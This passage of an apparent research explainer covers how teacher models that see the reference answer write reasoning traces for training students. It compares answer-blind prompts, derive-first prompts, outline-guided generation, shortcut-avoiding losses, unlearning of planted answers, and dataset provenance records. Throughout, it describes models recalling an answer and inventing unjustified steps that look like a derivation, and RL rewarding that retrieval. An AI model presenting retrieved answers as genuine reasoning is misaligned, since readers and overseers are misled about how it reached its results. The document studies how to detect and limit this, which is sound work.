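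Of the 750 invalid traces at the hardest level, 352 were too malformed for the program to read. Another 377 were readable and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in some step. Puduppully and colleagues give the example of a problem where each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that counts a manatee's organs by adding the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total, because both numbers are 21. A reader who doesn't check the trace against the problem could easily miss the mistake.

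Unnecessary steps are also poor evidence that a writer already had the result. In one model's training problems, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain of dependencies. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about another quantity in the same problem, the model sometimes kept calculating toward the last one. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. These steps came from a habit learned in training, though a reader might think the trace was working toward a result the writer already had.

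These results come from one small model on artificial problems, so the 31.6% doesn't carry over to the large models that generate most reasoning datasets. They do show that an auditor can't treat every invalid step before a correct answer as a sign of retrieval.

Whether a faulty step followed by a correct answer is suspicious depends partly on how likely an error is to produce that answer by luck. In iGSM, all arithmetic is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The problem in the flawed trace about 7^100 had thirteen possible remainders, so a calculation error could also have led to 9. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so when Claude Opus 4.5 ended a faulty AIME calculation with the correct answer, 237, luck was a much less likely explanation than memory.

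## How can a pipeline keep them out or limit the harm?

The simplest policy is to keep the answer out of the teacher's prompt and use it only afterwards, to filter out incorrect solutions. Lee and colleagues recommend this, and it requires no extra work for problems that the teacher can solve. Their student trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, compared with 90.8% for one trained on the source collection's own solutions, though the second student's training data also covered other subjects. For coding agents, the equivalent is to remove later commits and other copies of the fix before the teacher starts.

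Answer-blind generation loses the hardest problems. An answer-blind dataset from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, would lack almost half of the AIME questions that Mendes and colleagues collected. The developer can generate more attempts, find a stronger teacher or leave the problems out. Showing the answer only after a failure lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 4.0 points compared with leaving those problems out. The same method helped GPT-J on commonsense questions, so the choice depends on the task and the student.

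### Changing the instruction

A developer who does show the answer can still choose what to ask for. Lee and colleagues' standard answer-shown prompt gives the answer and requests reasoning that reaches it. To find out which part does the damage, they left the answer in the prompt and changed the request. A "derive-first" prompt tells the model to solve the problem from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. Two neutral prompts, which they call "final-check" and "out-of-band", include the answer without asking the model to argue toward it. These are the MATH-500 scores of Qwen3-8B students trained on the resulting traces:

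| Teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 95.1% | – |
| Answer, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Answer, derive-first | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Answer, final-check | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Answer, out-of-band | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Most of the damage comes from the request to justify the answer. The answer-first rate follows the same order, at 47.4% with the standard request, 36.0% with derive-first and 26.6% without the answer. The losses for the two neutral prompts may be slightly too low, because Lee and colleagues trained those students with a different memory-saving setup. An answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2% in a single run. Against that score, the losses would be about 2.5 and 1.9 points.

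A bigger limitation is that Qwen3-8B could solve all these problems without help. A model that can solve a problem can follow an instruction to derive the answer and ignore the copy in its prompt. If it can't solve the problem, it has to fail or write a step it can't justify, regardless of the instruction. Lee and colleagues don't report testing the gentler prompts separately on problems that the model can't solve.

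### Cleaning an existing dataset

If a dataset already contains answer-shown traces, the developer can discard those that state the answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' data, this rule would remove 438 of the 935 traces (46.8%). Students trained on the remaining 497 averaged 85.1% on MATH-500 over three runs, about 6 points higher than with all the traces but still 10 points lower than with answer-blind training. Changing the cutoff has little effect on the share of traces removed, which would be 43.4% at a 10% cutoff and 49.6% at 30%.

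Editing the bad traces worked even better. Lee and colleagues deleted only the line that first stated the answer in each of the 438 traces, typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, above that of the student trained on late answers. The 64.2% came from the lowest of the three runs on unedited traces, so the comparison exaggerates the gain, but 88.8% is still more than 20 points above the average of those runs, 67.3%.

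Deleting a line doesn't turn a retrieved solution into a derivation. Suppose a program removes "The remainder should be 9" from the flawed trace about 7^100. The next step is still to look for a 9 in the cycle of remainders, and the false argument about multiples of 4 still follows. A student model trained on the edited trace would no longer learn from it to open with a guess, but the edit also removes the clearest sign that the solution was retrieved. The phrase filter in the rare-disease study had a similar side effect.

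A filter can also check whether the teacher's reasons depend on the answer. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, trained an agent to decide when to compress its record of a long task. A teacher that knows the reference answer marks where the agent should have compressed the record and explains why. Filters reject explanations that reveal the answer, so the teacher has to cite something in the trajectory, such as repeated searches. The student can notice repeated searches too, which satisfies Robert and Qader's rule for safe privileged information. The trained agent solved 72.7% of tasks in a search benchmark, up from 63.5%, but this gain comes from the whole method and doesn't measure the filter's contribution.

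### Why hiding the answer can backfire

When Peng and colleagues told the teacher model to hide the answer, which seems like less work than filtering, its traces came to depend on the answer slightly more. A harsher prompt, which warned the model that it would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak, worked no better.

Peng and colleagues' explanation, that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it, comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. The theory predicts that the model will pay more attention to the answer when told to hide it, but Peng and colleagues leave testing this for future work. The increase in trajectory anchoring was small and varied by model. It was 5 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking but only 1.2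 points, from 49.6 to 50.8, for Qwen3-8B.

The derive-first prompt also tells the model to hold the answer back, yet it prevented most of the accuracy loss. This may be partly because it gives the model another task, solving the problem, and lets it state the answer at the end. The prompt that Peng and colleagues print in full is much stricter. It states three times that the explanation must not output or hint at any information from the solution, which would forbid even an honest derivation from reaching its result.

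The tasks also differ in whether the prompt determines the answer. It does for a math problem, so a capable model can find the answer independently. But many long replies could satisfy an open-ended request, so a trace that has to lead to the exact wording of one of them must depend on that reply to some extent.

Finally, Lee and colleagues measured the student's accuracy, while the evidence that hiding the answer backfires comes mainly from measurements of the traces. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the traces, hiding the answer raised its ArenaHard score from 50.8 to 51.5 but lowered its score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, from 38.2 to 35.5. A trace can apparently depend more on the answer and still be slightly better training text for some purposes.

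### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' own remedy, *structural skeleton-guided reasoning*, replaces the prohibition with a plan. The teacher sees the question and the answer, and first writes an outline of about 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as PLAN, INFR (inference), EVAL (checking) or BTRK (backtracking), and a short description of an operation without its result. "Calculate the ratio" is acceptable, but "calculate 0.5" is not. The teacher then writes a paragraph of reasoning for each step. A short outline for the remainder of 7^100 might be:

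> 1. PLAN: look for a power of 7 that leaves a remainder of 1.
> 2. INFR: use that power to reduce the exponent.
> 3. INFR: calculate the small power that remains.
> 4. EVAL: check the reduction of the exponent.

A teacher that follows this outline has to find 7^12 before it can get from the 100th power to the 4th, which leaves less room for the argument about multiples of 4.

The teacher can still see the answer during both stages, so the outline limits its influence only partly. Peng and colleagues express this as

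I(A; R | Q) ≤ I(A; S | Q) + I(A; R | Q, S),

where Q is the question, A the answer, S the outline and R the trace. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one text reveals about another when the texts after the bar are already known. The first term on the right is what the outline reveals about the answer. With eight tags, the choice of tag can carry at most 3 bits per step, or 30 bits in ten steps. An AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, needs only about 10 bits, so even the tags could in theory encode it. The second term, what the trace reveals beyond the outline, has no useful upper limit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the case for their method therefore rests on experiments.

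In their measurements, the outline lowered trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 33.3, and the other two kinds of anchoring by almost as much. They also fine-tuned a teacher to write in this format, because an ordinary model sometimes omitted tags or put results into the outline. The table shows how Qwen3-8B students performed:

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
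|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reverse generation | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline, by prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |

The outlined traces were best on every test, but the student still scored more than 25 points lower on AIME than without training. The outlined traces worked better on open-ended requests. In the smaller experiment with 16,000 requests, students scored 48.2 on ArenaHard with prompted outlines and 55.1 with the fine-tuned teacher, compared with 46.7 for the best of three answer-blind traces. Showing the teacher the answer can therefore help when the answer is a polished reply that the teacher would struggle to reproduce.

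It is unclear how much of the gain comes from reduced dependence on the answer. Peng and colleagues didn't train a student on outlined traces written without the answer, so planning may help by itself. Their formulas for training the student also include the answer as an input. The student won't have the answer in use, and they don't explain how it learns to work without it.

### Learning from an expert without the shortcuts

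An outline can't supply an idea that the teacher doesn't have. Mendes and colleagues therefore gave the teacher an expert's solution and, for reasoning models, had the student and the informed teacher write each trace together. Some forced steps remain, so they use a loss function intended to keep the student from learning them.

To build this loss, Mendes and colleagues create a version of the model that is especially prone to shortcuts. A program reduces the expert's solution to its numbers, so that the prompt for the 7^100 problem might give the final answer as 9 and list 12, 8, 4, 49 and 10 as intermediate results. With only these numbers to go on, the model tends to jump from one known result to the next. At each token, training then minimizes

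KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ shortcut model), with γ = 0.1.

The KL divergence is the same measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities as in self-distillation. The first term pulls the student toward the teacher, which has the full solution, and the second pushes it away from the shortcut model. Like the corrections for self-distillation, this reduces the solution's unwanted influence without removing the solution. The ideal student would give each token a probability proportional to

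(p_teacher / p_shortcut^γ)^(1/(1−γ)).

Suppose a trace has just stated that 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^4. In this example, with invented numbers, the teacher assigns a probability of 40% to "because" and 60% to "so", while the shortcut model assigns 10% to "because" and 90% to "so". The student's target is then 45% for "because" and 55% for "so". This makes the student slightly more likely than the teacher to justify the step.

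After training on the 417 AIME problems it had failed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved mainly when it had many attempts at each question:

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | At least one success in 128, before | At least one success in 128, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

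By contrast, STaR-style rationalization and training on the expert solutions as written both made the model worse, though Mendes and colleagues show those results only in a chart. With 128 attempts and only 1,000 possible answers, a model could score higher on AIME by making more varied guesses. This is less likely to explain the gains on BeyondAIME, where the answers have no upper limit.

The two parts of the method contribute unevenly. Writing traces together helped Qwen3-8B, but Qwen2.5 did slightly better when the teacher wrote alone. Removing the push away from the shortcut model lowered the 128-attempt score on BeyondAIME from 46% to 44%, a difference of two questions. When Mendes and colleagues trained the student to imitate the shortcut model, it scored 38.1%, below the untrained model's 41.0%. This suggests that the shortcut model represents a bad habit, though the differences are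 small.

Qwen3 models trained with 669 Olympiad proofs did about as well as the untrained ones while using half as many tokens. But the tests allowed at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Kaur and colleagues' self-distilled students also did well under short limits but fell behind at 32,000 tokens, so the trained Qwen3 models might also fall behind when allowed to reason for longer. The method didn't help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics. It also requires expert solutions, which can cost more than $1,000 each for difficult new problems.

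### Unlearning memorized answers

A teacher that has memorized an answer can retrieve it whatever the prompt contains. Wang and colleagues, who had planted wrong answers in models' memories, tried to weaken this kind of retrieval during RL. Their starting point is the score that GRPO gives each attempt at a problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. If two attempts derive the answer and six fail, each derivation has an advantage of 1.73. If four of the six failed attempts instead recall the right answer and invent the steps, each derivation's advantage drops to 0.58, and each recalled solution has the same advantage. Training then reinforces derivation less and also reinforces retrieval.

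Wang and colleagues' method, FARL, adds an unlearning step after each GRPO update. This step makes the model less likely to give the correct answer directly after the question, with no reasoning in between. The model can still earn the reward by reasoning its way to the answer. They trained R1-Llama-8B on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and logic:

| | Before training | RL | RL with unlearning |
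|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the planted answer | 38.1% | 26.2% | 23.4% |
| Followed the misleading cue | 37.8% | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Accuracy in mathematics and logic | 72.5% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy in other subjects | 71.6% | 74.5% | 75.7% |

RL accounts for most of the improvement. Unlearning added 2.2 points of accuracy in mathematics and logic and 1.2 in other subjects, and slightly lengthened the traces. The model still gave the planted answer almost a quarter of the time. Because the test plants new wrong answers, it measures how readily the model relies on memory in general, not whether it has forgotten the answers it was trained to unlearn. A model might even learn to delay a remembered answer without forgetting it.

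Wang and colleagues wanted to improve the model itself and didn't use it as a teacher, so it is unknown whether unlearning would make its traces better training data. It is also unknown whether the method works on very large models. A more direct way to avoid memorized solutions is to use problems published after the teacher's training data was collected.

### Recording how each trace was written

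People who use a dataset need to know what precautions its developer took. Lee and colleagues' release is a good model because it includes the exact prompts for all five conditions, the answer-blind and answer-shown traces for the 935 problems, and metadata on how each trace was generated. Anyone can remove the answer-shown traces or repeat the comparison with another student.

A larger dataset could do this with a few extra columns. They should record whether the prompt included an answer, a hint or a full solution, and whether the teacher had first failed without it. They should also record the instruction, since the same visible answer lowered the scores of Lee and colleagues' student models by 0.7 to 16.2 points depending on the instruction. Finally, they should note any line or phrase that a program later deleted, because the edit may have removed the only sign of a retrieved solution.

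If the teacher is an agent, the record should also list the tools and network access it had. For a coding trajectory, the record should include the starting commit and whether later commits were still on the disk. A pipeline can easily save these details as it runs, but they are hard to reconstruct once the dataset contains only questions, rationales and answers.

The developer usually can't record whether the teacher remembered the answer, but it would help to record when the solution became public and when the teacher's training data ends. If the solution was public before that cutoff, the developer can test the teacher on an altered version of the problem and set the original trace aside if the teacher fails.
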